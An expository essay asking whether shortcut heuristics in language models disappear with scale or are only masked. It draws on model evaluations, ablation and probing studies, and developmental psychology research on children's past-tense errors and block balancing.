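# Do Flawed Heuristics Vanish as Language Models Scale, or Are They Only Masked?

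## The question and how it can be tested

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text from an enormous number of examples. In the process it picks up heuristics, or rules of thumb, which give the right answer in most of the cases it encounters and the wrong one in some recognisable class of others. Machine-learning researchers usually call them shortcuts. Larger and longer-trained models often stop making the errors that reveal a heuristic. The heuristic may be gone, or it may still be active inside the model but outweighed by something else, in which case the errors can come back.

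OpenAI's GPT-OSS models come in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked both whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. On all six phrasings of the question, the smaller model preferred walking, which leaves the car at home, and the larger one preferred driving. Accuracy alone would suggest that the larger model had overcome the error. Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should have made no difference if the larger model's answer depended on the need to bring the car, but its preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should matter. The larger model answered correctly because its preference for walking was so weak, even for coffee 10 metres away, that the mention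 of washing a car was enough to change its answer to driving.

### Shortcuts, and why accuracy does not expose them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes various failures as examples of shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test examples from the same source as the training examples but fails on examples that differ systematically from them. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them fails when shown a cow on a beach.

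In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No number of additional pictures from the same source could show which rule the network was using.

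Animals can also succeed at a task by using a cue the experimenter didn't intend. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story, recalled by a colleague, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint.

The same thing happens in language models of a more realistic size. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of a final layer and in the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, so those scores alone would not have revealed how differently the copies handled pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer"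 and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on those pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest a rule of caution, adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results just as well. The rule does not help much when a model has learned something better, because the question is then what happened to the shortcut.

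### Removal, masking and reuse

There are three main possibilities. In *removal*, the parts that computed the heuristic are gone, so no context brings the error back. In *masking*, the model still computes the heuristic, but something else outweighs it only in some contexts. In *reuse*, the parts that computed the heuristic remain as inputs to a better method, which fails without them. These can be mixed, since a part that feeds the better method may also still make the old answer more likely.

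A calculation with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. In it, the model's preference for the wrong answer is the strength of the shortcut minus the strength of whatever corrects it, so the model answers wrongly when the result is positive. At the start, the shortcut has strength 4 and the correction has strength 1, so the preference is 4 − 1 = +3 and the model answers wrongly. We then improve the model in two different ways, and afterwards halve the correction.

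| Change | Preference for the wrong answer | After halving the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Removal (the shortcut drops to 0) | 0 − 1 = −1, right | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, still right |
| Masking (the correction grows to 6) | 4 − 6 = −2, right | 4 − 3 = +1, wrong again |

Both models pass the test before they are disturbed, and the masked one passes by the wider margin, so choosing the more confident model would mean choosing the fragile one. The masked model fails once it loses more than a third of its correction, whereas the other still leans slightly toward the right answer as long as any correction remains.

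In a model that reuses the shortcut's parts, the correction depends on those parts. If the correction is always one and a half times the shortcut's output, the total is again 4 − 6 = −2, and the model looks just like the masked one. When the shortcut's parts are switched off, the masked model improves to 0 − 6 = −6, while the model that reuses them goes to 0 − 0 = 0 and has no preference.

The disturbance here weakens the correction but not the shortcut. In a real model, a disturbance might weaken both, and if it weakens them equally, the masked model still answers correctly. Masking therefore makes it possible for the error to return, but how likely that is depends on the kind of disturbance.

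### Inside a language model

Judging how fair a picture this subtraction gives requires a few terms. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them.

*Attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how they work in models that write text: a head reads from the current and earlier positions and adds what it computes to the list at the current position. A layer contains many heads, and later heads can read what earlier heads added.

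At the end, the model converts the final list into one score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. A last step turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains that a logit is roughly the sum of what the parts contributed, because every part works by adding. The sum is not exact because the model also rescales the total. The subtraction above is a crude version of this sum, since it puts all the parts that favour the wrong answer in one group and all the parts that oppose it in another, and real parts may not divide so neatly.

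During *pretraining*, the long first phase of training, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a huge body of general text. During *fine-tuning*, which follows and is usually much shorter, developers adjust the same parameters using chosen examples or feedback on the model's answers, to suit the model to a task or a way of answering.

### What "scale" covers

People who say that an error "goes away with scale" may mean different things by scale. A model can have more parameters, train for longer, or write out some reasoning before it answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, counts this extra computation at answering time as a kind of scaling. Fine-tuning is none of these, but two commercial models of different sizes have often been fine-tuned differently as well, so a comparison between them may mix all four changes.

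Using a larger model, training longer or fine-tuning, and reasoning before answering differ in whether they can remove a heuristic. A larger model is generally a separate network with its own training, not the smaller network with something taken out. In that comparison, "gone" can only mean that the larger network does not contain the machinery, whether it lost it or never built it. Longer training and fine-tuning change the same network, so researchers can save copies along the way and check when a heuristic appeared and whether it is still there. Reasoning before answering changes no parameters, so it can at most mask a heuristic. The machinery behind the quick wrong answer is still in place when the model next answers without reasoning.

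Child development is only an analogy here, and a partial one. The closest parallel is with length of training, since both follow one learner over time. Some of children's skills follow a U-shaped curve, starting well, getting worse and then recovering, and the same pattern appears in neural networks. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) treats such parallels as useful frameworks for thinking about how abilities form. But a child's brain matures while the child learns, and researchers can't save a copy of a child to compare with the same child years later, as they can with a model. Studies of children can therefore show what a surviving heuristic looks like from outside, but they can't establish what happens in a transformer.

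### Four kinds of evidence

One way to look for a hidden heuristic is to put the learner under pressure or change the context and see whether the old error returns. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024) did this with people. Volunteers read one, two or three statements, which then disappeared, and answered a yes-or-no question about who did what to whom. Accuracy fell from 92.8% with one statement to 80.9% with three.

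That alone could be forgetting, but accuracy also depended on the type of question. When the right answer was "yes", accuracy stayed above 94% in every condition. When it was "no" and the question reused the statement's words in different roles, accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 67.3%. Asami and Sugawara conclude that people under load remember the words without analysing the grammar, though they can analyse a sentence fully when a task such as proofreading requires it.

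The same kind of test works on a model. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning (2026)*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 20 trials with a short reasoning prompt. When the same prompt was placed inside two long production prompts, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other. An error that returns like this is strong evidence that the heuristic was not removed, provided the model still answers easier control questions correctly. Otherwise, its performance may have declined overall. If the error doesn't return, that is much weaker evidence that the heuristic is gone, because perhaps nobody has tried the right pressure yet.

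Paired tests use two nearly identical questions with different right answers. In one set of 100 pairs from Li and colleagues, a small edit, such as changing a heavy couch to a lamp, removes the obstacle that rules out the easy option. Their score is S = p(A) − p(R), where p(A) is how often the model picks the careful option when the obstacle applies and p(R) is how often it does so when the obstacle is absent. A model that always picks the careful option is right whenever the obstacle applies but scores S = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 picked it in essentially every trial where the obstacle applied, but also in 18% of trials where it did not, for a score of 0.82.

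Such a test detects a blanket preference that happens to give the right answers. It does not distinguish removal from masking, and Li and colleagues make no claims about internal computation. A model that masks a heuristic could still score a perfect 1 if its correction reached 6 whenever the obstacle was present and stayed at zero otherwise. Varying the strength of the misleading cue, as they did with distance, is more informative, because an answer that changes with an irrelevant cue shows that the cue still influences the model.

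In *ablation*, researchers disable an internal part of the model, or replace that part's output with an average or with its output on unrelated text, and measure what changes. A related method, activation patching, copies an internal state from one run into another. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), one run completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the other "The Colosseum is in". If copying a single state from the first run into the second shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, that state carried the relevant information.

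Disabling part of a model is the only one of the four methods that directly tests whether that part makes a difference, and it is how reuse was discovered. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found nine attention heads in BERT that seemed to compute simple features such as repeated words. Disabling three of them together cut accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6% but barely changed accuracy on the standard test. If the heads had served only the shortcut, disabling them should have helped, so the better method needed them too. Oddly, the model still gave the shortcut's answer, so those three heads cannot have been its only source.

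Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once because it disturbs everything downstream, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region.

In language models, Rushing and Nanda found that later parts often make up for a disabled head, so an ablation understates the head's importance. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but disabling it may lower the logit by only 0.2 because other parts supply the missing 0.3. They thought the effect too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they gradually weakened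 the main signal behind true-or-false verdicts and measured how 81 small downstream components responded. Of these, 52 behaved as counterweights. They opposed the signal in proportion to its strength even before it was weakened, so what looked like repair was their opposition shrinking along with the signal.

If they are right, these models ordinarily contain parts that persistently oppose each other, as masking requires. But their evidence does not extend to flawed heuristics. The weakened signal supported the correct verdict, and they had chosen the components for their links to words about truth and falsity.

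The last kind of evidence is a trace in the model's internal states. Researchers train a small separate classifier, a *probe*, to read some property off those states. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) used probes on versions of BERT whose training had discouraged them from treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another. With one of the more effective methods, accuracy on the misleading cases rose from 38.9% to 75.3%. But a probe's accuracy at detecting whether a pair of sentences shared its words also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%.

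That trace is not enough to establish masking. Hu and colleagues stress that a model may not use the information a probe can read. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent either, since it may be encoded in a form too complicated for a simple classifier. A sound method for comparing two sentences might also start by checking whether they share their words. The trace alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the shortcut has been suppressed, reused in a sound method, or left over and unused by the rest of the model.

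## The past tense: why children say "goed"

The rule "add -ed" gives the right past tense for most English verbs but fails for about 180 irregular ones, such as "go" and "come". Many children say "went" at first, later sometimes say "goed", and eventually return to "went". Their accuracy on irregular verbs therefore follows a U-shaped curve. Psychologists call the error *overregularization*, because the child applies a regular pattern to an exception. Parents almost never say "goed", so children must have picked up the pattern and extended it themselves.

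### How deep the U is

*Overregularization in language acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, 1992) found that children use errors like "goed" alongside correct forms like "went". Textbooks often describe a stage in which "goed" replaces "went" altogether, but the study found no such stage in 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from the everyday speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5%, and it stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years. Children used correct forms for an extended period before their first error, and the dip in accuracy that followed was shallow. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), an earlier draft of the study, quotes a boy named Abe who said "Daddy comed" and then, in his next utterance, "a doctor came".

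Children's first errors like "goed" coincided with reliable use of -ed on regular verbs, when they stopped saying things like "Yesterday I walk". *Why do children say "breaked"?* (Marcus, 1996) reports that before his first errors, a boy called Adam used the past tense on 8% of the regular verbs that needed it, compared with 73% during the period of errors. Marcus and colleagues found no support for the idea that children learn more and more regular verbs until the regular pattern overwhelms the exceptions. Error rates did not rise with the number or share of regular verbs in the parents' speech, the child's speech or the child's vocabulary.

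### Blocking

Marcus and colleagues' explanation, the *blocking* account, combines a memory for irregular forms with a rule that can add -ed to any verb. To put "go" in the past tense, a speaker searches memory for its past form. If the search finds "went", that form blocks the rule. If the search fails, the rule applies and the speaker says "goed". Children's searches fail more often because they have heard each irregular form fewer times than adults have.

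The same account explains why a correct period comes first. A child who hasn't yet learned the rule and can't retrieve "went" says "go". Suppose this happens on 5 of every 100 attempts. The researchers' error rate leaves out bare forms like "go", so the child scores 100% correct. Once the child learns the rule, they say "goed" in those five cases, and the score drops to 95%. If practice later cuts the failures to one in 100, the score rises to 99%. The result is a U-shaped curve, although the child's memory never got worse.

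Correction seems to play little part in the recovery. The 1990 draft reproduces an exchange in which a child said that a teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. An adult twice used "held" in reply, but the child kept saying "holded". On the blocking account, hearing "held" still helps, because it strengthens the memory that will eventually block the rule.

Two other findings fit this explanation. Marcus reports that 18 of 19 children tended to get a verb wrong less often the more their parents used its irregular form. Children also made errors somewhat less often on verbs that sound like other irregular verbs, as "sing" sounds like "ring" and "drink". Similar-sounding regular verbs did not make errors more likely. For example, knowing "healed" and "peeled" did not make children more likely to say "feeled".

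If the account is right, adults never unlearn the rule. They need it for new verbs, and each irregular form they know suppresses it for one verb only. They therefore still apply the rule whenever they don't recall an irregular form for the verb. Many adults say "strived", for example, because they rarely hear "strove". They also say that soldiers "ringed" a city, although they know "rang", because this verb comes from the noun "ring" and has no irregular form of its own. Even with familiar verbs, Marcus puts the adult error rate at about one in 25,000 opportunities, compared with 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first-graders and 1% for fourth-graders.

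This is close to masking, although the rule here is worth keeping. It is masking in the strict sense only if an adult's brain works out "goed" each time and rejects it. The brain may instead find "went" and never start on "goed", and we can't tell which from errors alone.

### Longer periods of error

The blocking account predicts low error rates, because a child who knows an irregular form should apply the regular rule to that verb only in occasional lapses. Maratsos, in *More overregularizations after all* (2000), argued that average error rates were misleading. He favoured a *competition* account, in which a child at first finds both "ate" and "eated" acceptable. The child keeps hearing only "ate", so the tendency to say "eated" gradually fades.

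Competition would also produce low average error rates. Recordings typically capture only 1–2% of what a child says, and a common verb may pass through its period of errors in a few weeks, so later correct uses far outnumber the recorded errors. Common verbs also dominate any average over all utterances. In Abe's recordings, "say" alone counted almost twice as much as all his rarest verbs together. Adam's overall error rate was 3.6%, but it was 54% for the 22 of his 53 irregular verbs that appeared fewer than ten times in his recordings.

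Abe's overall error rate was 24%. He used "ate" correctly in the first month of recording, at the age of two years and five months, but took months to stop making errors with "eat". Of the 15 irregular verbs he used most, eight showed a slow decline in errors like this one, and only "fall" showed the sudden drop that Maratsos thought blocking predicted. Three others never showed a clear decline, and three never had more than scattered errors. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, since Abe did well on a vocabulary test and began marking the past tense reliably at an earlier age than Adam did. Maratsos showed that how common each verb was and how it sounded explained much of the variation in Abe's record, which Marcus and colleagues had called "chaotic".

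A denser set of recordings supported him. *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* (Maslen, Theakston and colleagues, 2004) analysed 330 hours of one boy, "Brian", talking with his mother from age two to almost four. For much of that time, the recordings captured 8–10% of his speech. He produced 107 overregularized verbs and 1,263 correct irregular ones, an error rate of 7.8%. In one group of recordings, just before he turned three, the rate reached 43.5%.

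Brian's errors with "go" are hard to explain by a weak memory. Before his first recorded error, the tapes contain 21 correct uses of "went" by him and 1,040 by his mother, which suggests that he had heard it more than ten thousand times. He then made errors with "go" for about two months, while his errors with "come" lasted nearly a year.

Brian also said "droved". To produce it, he must have retrieved "drove", so "drove" should have blocked the rule. The 1990 draft explained such forms as cases where the speaker retrieves the irregular word but not the information that it is already past tense, and so treats it as a new verb. That could account for occasional slips, but Brian said "droved" ten times and "drived" only once. Still, those ten make up most of his 16 errors of this type, so the evidence comes mainly from one verb in one child.

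Brian's errors became frequent at two years and ten months, shortly after the regular verbs in his speech came to outnumber the irregular ones. His errors with plurals, such as "mans", had begun three months before his first errors with verbs, and regular nouns had outnumbered irregular ones from the start. Both facts fit the explanation that Marcus and colleagues had rejected, in which a growing majority of regular words leads children to treat irregular words as regular. One child can't overturn a result from 83 children, but sparse recordings could easily have missed the pattern in the others.

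In the competition account, children stop saying "goed" as its pull gradually weakens, not simply because the stored form "went" blocks it. In both the competition and blocking accounts, children can still add "-ed" to other verbs. Maratsos pointed out that competition is compatible with a mental rule as well as with a network that has no rule.

### A network without a rule

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), had already built a network that made children's errors without containing a rule. It had a set of input units for features of a verb's sound, a set of output units for features of its past tense, and an adjustable connection from every input to every output. Each output unit i added up what it received:

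net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j

Here a_j is 1 if the verb has sound feature j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_ij is the strength of the connection. The unit then turned on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T))

where θ_i is the unit's threshold and T controls how random its response is. After each attempt, a learning procedure compared the output with the correct past tense. If a unit had stayed off when it should have been on, the procedure slightly strengthened its connections from the active inputs and lowered its threshold. If the unit had wrongly turned on, the procedure did the opposite.

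Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times each, and it learned them well. They then added 410 more verbs, which made 80% of the total regular, and trained it on the whole list 190 times. As soon as the new verbs were added, the network began to overregularize verbs it had already mastered, and then it slowly recovered.

The model needed no separate suppressor, because the same sum handles the pattern and its exceptions. This example uses invented contributions to an output unit that stands for part of the -ed ending, with θ = 0 and T = 1. When the input is "go", the sounds it shares with regular verbs contribute +3 and its distinctive sounds contribute −1. The sum is +2, so the unit turns on 88% of the time. More practice with "went" changes the second contribution to −5, so the sum falls to −2 and the unit turns on 12%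 of the time. The +3 remains because regular verbs with similar sounds depend on it. In a real network, training would adjust both contributions at once, but it can't remove the first without causing errors on those verbs.

This is masking by simple addition. The connections that hold back the regular ending work the same way as all the others, so researchers who open up a network should not expect to find a distinct part that switches the shortcut off.

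### Did the training words cause the dip?

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince raised many objections to the network, including that it could not represent some words and could learn rules found in no human language. They also argued that Rumelhart and McClelland had produced the dip in the U-shaped curve themselves by suddenly flooding the network with regular verbs. Nothing similar seemed to happen to children. Marcus and colleagues' 1990 draft recounts that a child's vocabulary usually takes off at about 18 months, more than a year before the first errors. The share of regular verbs in the vocabularies that Pinker and Prince examined stayed near 50% throughout, and regular verbs made up only 20–30% of the verbs that parents used.

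Plunkett and Marchman, in *From rote learning to system building* (1993), answered with a network that had an extra layer and a vocabulary that grew gradually. It too moved from learning verbs one by one to treating them systematically, and it made errors on irregular verbs. The shift depended on how many regular and irregular verbs it had been trained on. Marcus replied that this training schedule also changed abruptly. New verbs came slowly at first, so that the network could learn each one individually, and then quickly, and the errors began when the pace increased.

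Later models dispensed with the change altogether. Ramscar and Yarlett (2007), in *Linguistic Self-Correction in the Absence of Feedback*, modelled plurals such as "mice", with every noun coming up equally often throughout. The strength a_i of each learned form grows by

Δa_i = η(1 − a_i)(1 + s Σ_j a_j)

where η is the learning rate, s sets how much similar words help, and the sum covers the other words with the same kind of plural. Regular plurals help one another, so they grow quickly and at first drown out "mice". But the factor (1 − a_i) slows growth as a form nears its maximum strength of 1. The regular plurals level off, "mice" catches up, and the errors stop without any correction or blocking device. The model also led to a surprising prediction, which held up in experiments: children got better at irregular plurals simply by producing plurals, even when the ones they produced were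 wrong.

In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained a neural network on a fixed mixture of regular examples and exceptions. The regular examples followed a wave-shaped curve, y = sin(2πx), but between x = 0.55 and x = 0.70 the correct answer was 0.8 higher. Sabatelli measured how far the network's answers in the middle of that stretch lay above the regular curve. A gap of 0 meant the network was following the rule, and a gap of 0.8 meant it had learned the exception. The average gap over 20 runs fell from about 0.65 to 0.43 during training, then climbed towards 0.8. The fall was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the examples, and almost zero when they made up 40%.

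But the early success may not have been learning. The regular curve averages about −0.70 over the stretch Sabatelli measured, so a network that answered zero everywhere would score 0.70, and an untrained network's answers usually lie near zero. Sabatelli also tried three other regular curves. The dip was missing for just one of them, the only one for which answering zero would put the network on the wrong side of the rule. The experiment does show a network moving towards a rule and then back to the exceptions while its training data stay the same. It is weaker evidence that the network first learned the exceptions and then lost them, as children seem to do with "went".

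Looking back on 25 years of argument, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was "not clear who 'won' the debate".

### Overregularization in language models

These networks only turned one verb form into another, whereas language models learn from running text, as children do from running speech. Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, trained models of about 8.5 to 30 million parameters on about 5 million words of speech to children, Wikipedia, or both. They wrote 1,000 sets of sentences such as "John wrote this article", "John writed this article" and "John wroted this article", and checked during training which version each model rated most probable. At each check they counted only verbs whose present and past forms had already appeared in the model's training. They repeated every training run with five random starting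 points.

No model followed the children's curve when results were averaged over all verbs. Most models that read text letter by letter and predicted what came next showed a dip, but they started at around 50% correct or below and ended not much above it. A child-like curve appeared for one group of verbs, which includes "bring", "buy" and "teach", and was clearest for "have" and "make". After a brief initial phase of errors, an 11-million-parameter model preferred the correct forms, then the overregularized ones, then gradually the correct ones again.

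For five of the eight groups of verbs, the models still preferred the wrong forms late in training. With "build", "bend" and "spend", they did so about 90% of the time. They can't have learned this by copying, since overregularized forms made up only 0.49% of the past-tense verbs in the speech to children. Haga and colleagues suspect that the models were too small or were trained on too little text, and that some test sentences didn't show that the past tense was needed. They note that a 2018 network that only converted verbs to the past tense got nearly all its training verbs right. Its overall accuracy didn't dip, although individual verbs wavered between right and wrong forms.

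Haga and colleagues did not look inside their models, so it is unknown whether the tendency to produce "haved" persisted after the models had returned to "had". The nearest evidence comes from a study in which irregular forms became less common. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed successive generations of language models, with later models learning from text that earlier ones wrote. By the tenth generation, irregular English verb forms had declined by 42.7%. Rare forms were lost first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" still appeared in 94% of the places that called for it in the tenth. Rare irregular verbs have often become regular in the history of English too. Because the study compares generations, it can't show that any one model was suppressing the regular ending, but it does show that models used the regular ending instead as irregular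 forms declined.

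## Block balancing and the theory of representational redescription

In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory* (1974), the psychologists Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder asked children in Geneva to balance wooden blocks across a metal bar one centimetre wide. In this task, the experimenter can change the conditions while a child is making errors and see whether an earlier ability comes back. This makes it more informative than verb errors, which don't show whether an older child still works out "goed" before saying "went".

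### The blocks

Some blocks weighed the same on both sides and so balanced at the middle. Others had an obvious extra weight at one end. A third kind looked even but had a weight hidden inside one end, and one block could not balance without a counterweight. The study included 44 children aged about four and a half to nine and a half, and 23 of them returned about a year later. Each child first balanced one cylinder on top of another, which ruled out clumsiness as an explanation for later failures.

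Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder thought that a child who only wants a block to stay up would see balancing it off-centre as a success, while a child who believes that everything balances in the middle would see the same result as a counterexample.

In *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism*, Thomas and Johnson summarise what the three age groups did. Four- and five-year-olds moved each block over the bar, letting go and catching it, until they balanced it by feel. Six- and seven-year-olds made more errors than the younger children because they kept starting from the geometric centre. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused first to judge the block, and some explained that one side might be heavier.

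Spensley (1995), in *Representational Redescription and the Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, relays more details from Karmiloff-Smith's 1984 account. The middle group called the uneven blocks impossible to balance and kept trying to balance them at the centre, even when the experimenter left an identical block balanced on the bar. But these children succeeded when they closed their eyes.

The children had therefore not lost the ability to balance blocks by feel, but their theory that blocks balance at the middle overrode it. This is masking in reverse, since a flawed heuristic hid a better method. Spensley found no quantitative data in either the 1974 paper or the 1984 account, so it is unclear how many children could balance the blocks again with their eyes closed.

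A shortcut may also explain a dip in performance at a younger age. Bever (1982), in *Regressions in Mental Development*, describes an experiment in which children chose between two rows of sweets and ate the row they chose. The experimenter had rearranged the rows so that the one with fewer sweets was longer. Two-year-olds almost always chose the row with more sweets, and six-year-olds also succeeded, but four-year-olds tended to take the longer row. Bever and Jacques Mehler thought the four-year-olds had adopted a time-saving rule that whatever looks bigger has more. The dip alone does not show whether the four-year-olds could still have compared the numbers.

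### Recoding what already works

Karmiloff-Smith later explained such dips by *representational redescription*, which her *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994) defines as a process by which information in a mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that mind. A child who balances blocks by feel responds to their weight but can't use that information for anything else. Redescription recodes the information into a form that the rest of the mind can use.

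The theory has one implicit level of knowledge and three explicit ones. At the implicit level, the child can carry out a procedure but can't use the knowledge in it for anything else. At the first explicit level, other mental processes can use parts of that knowledge, though the child can't yet describe those parts. At the later levels, the child becomes aware of the knowledge and can eventually put it into words.

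Butler (2007), in *Evaluating the Utility and Validity of the Representational Redescription Model*, sets out a version of these levels that Karen Pine and colleagues devised for balancing beams:

| Level | Even beams | Uneven beams | Child's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | balances | balances | none |
| Abstraction, nonverbal | balances | fails | none |
| Abstraction, verbal | balances | fails | weight |
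| Fully explicit | balances | balances | weight and distance |

A child who balances everything is at either the lowest level or the highest, and only the explanation shows which.

McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, repeats a similar example from Karmiloff-Smith about language. The French phrase "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief", and children first use it correctly for both. Later, a child may say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", which is wrong but keeps the two meanings apart. The child eventually drops the extra word and sounds just as before, but according to Karmiloff-Smith, a different kind of knowledge now underlies the phrase.

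In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, children must first perform a task reliably, and that success sets off the recoding of what they know. Jean Piaget, in whose laboratory she trained, thought instead that children advance when they run into conflicts and contradictions. Her theory explains why performance can get worse even when no failure has prompted a change.

### What the theory predicts for an old heuristic

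The theory also holds that the mind keeps its earlier representations. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, describes the result as an array of representations at several levels, from which a child can use whichever suits the task. This counts against the idea that learning removes an old procedure. The procedure should return when the context favours it, as balancing by feel did when the children closed their eyes.

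The prediction about reuse is less clear. A new representation derives from an old one, but if it is a separate copy, it could keep working after the original is gone. That would be a weaker dependence than in BERT, where disabling the attention heads behind simple features also broke the better method.

The oldest children may come closer to true reuse. In the 1984 account, they still tried the middle of the block first, shifted it by feel when it fell, and then applied what they had learned to similar blocks. The centre rule had become a first guess, which is worth keeping because it is right for every evenly weighted block.

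Larsen, Venkadasalam and Ganea (2020) note in *Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance* that the children in the 1974 study tended to keep their existing theory and make up a separate one for blocks that didn't fit it. The centre rule could therefore also survive by applying to fewer blocks, much as the "-ed" rule survives alongside "went".

The evidence for these two kinds of survival is uneven. Having children close their eyes showed that balancing by feel survived beneath the centre rule, but it did not test whether the centre rule survives as a belief in children who have learned about weight. These children still start at the middle, which suggests that it does, but a child without that belief might also start there because it is a sensible place to begin.

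### Replications and drawings

Spensley repeated part of the experiment with 30 children. The percentages who balanced each of four small blocks show a clear dip at age five:

| Age | Even | Slightly uneven | Visibly uneven | Very uneven, hidden weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
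| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

But the four-year-olds did not fit the theory. Only one of the five balanced the very uneven block. All five tended to start near the middle and took longer when the balance point was further from it. Many of the older children were at in-between stages, able to balance some uneven blocks but not others, and only some of the five-year-olds insisted on the centre. Spensley points out that the 1974 paper described seven patterns of behaviour, which Karmiloff-Smith later reduced to three. One of the original seven was a mild preference for the centre among younger children.

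The dip itself is weak evidence. No age group had more than eight children, the four-year-olds' bar was more than twice as wide as the other children's, and three five-year-olds gave up so readily that Spensley excluded them. Spensley conceded that the experiment should have been rerun.

Larsen and colleagues also found an in-between group in a larger sample of 102 five-year-olds. These children had one theory for balancing two objects of equal weight and another for objects of different weights, and one of the two was wrong.

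Butler's results were more favourable. Children tested over four sessions tended to go through a stable period before advancing, and their explanations could improve without any change in how well they balanced the beams. This supports the idea that stability comes before recoding, but not necessarily that success does, since a child who always fails with uneven beams is also stable. Butler also notes that Karmiloff-Smith usually fitted the theory to results after the fact.

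A child's level may not even carry over from one balancing task to another. In *Children's behaviour and cognitions across different balance tasks*, Messer, Pine and Butler found that 86 children aged five to seven did not think about balance the same way across tasks. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder had seen something similar when 22 of the children in their study also built toy railways. A child might treat failure as a test of a theory in one task and simply as a failure in the other.

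The theory fared worse with drawings. Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a person, house or animal "that does not exist". Children aged four to six changed the size or shape of parts, whereas those aged eight to ten also moved parts around or added parts from other kinds of things. She suggested that the younger children had a fixed drawing routine that they could not interrupt. In a follow-up, seven of eight young children who tried to draw a man with two heads laboriously drew two whole bodies.

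Spensley asked 15 children, aged four to six, for more specific drawings, such as a man with too many of something or with legs in the wrong place. Only one child failed any of these requests, and every child made some changes partway through a drawing. Ten other children copied pictures, taking an average of 99.7 seconds for a two-headed man and 98.9 for a man with a hat and bow tie, although only the second head should have required them to interrupt the routine. Karmiloff-Smith accepted these criticisms and came to regard drawing as a poor test, because a child can see from a half-finished picture where to resume. But she still held that early procedures have a fixed order.

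A dip in accuracy may not require recoding. Spensley discusses Robert Siegler's work with a balance scale, on which children predict which side will go down. Suppose one side has three weights two steps from the centre, and the other has one weight four steps away. A young child who counts only the weights picks the first side, which is correct. An older child notices that weight favours one side and distance the other, and guesses. A still older child multiplies, compares 3 × 2 = 6 with 1 × 4 = 4, and picks the first side again. Accuracy on this problem falls and recovers, even though each method uses more of the relevant facts than the one before.

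### Whether networks can redescribe what they learn

Another complaint was that nobody had specified how the recoding works. Abrahamsen wrote that the theory offered an insight and the inspiration for a model, but no concrete design. According to Thomas and Johnson, Karmiloff-Smith eventually gave up her 1986 version, with its particular phases and levels, and became more interested in neural networks.

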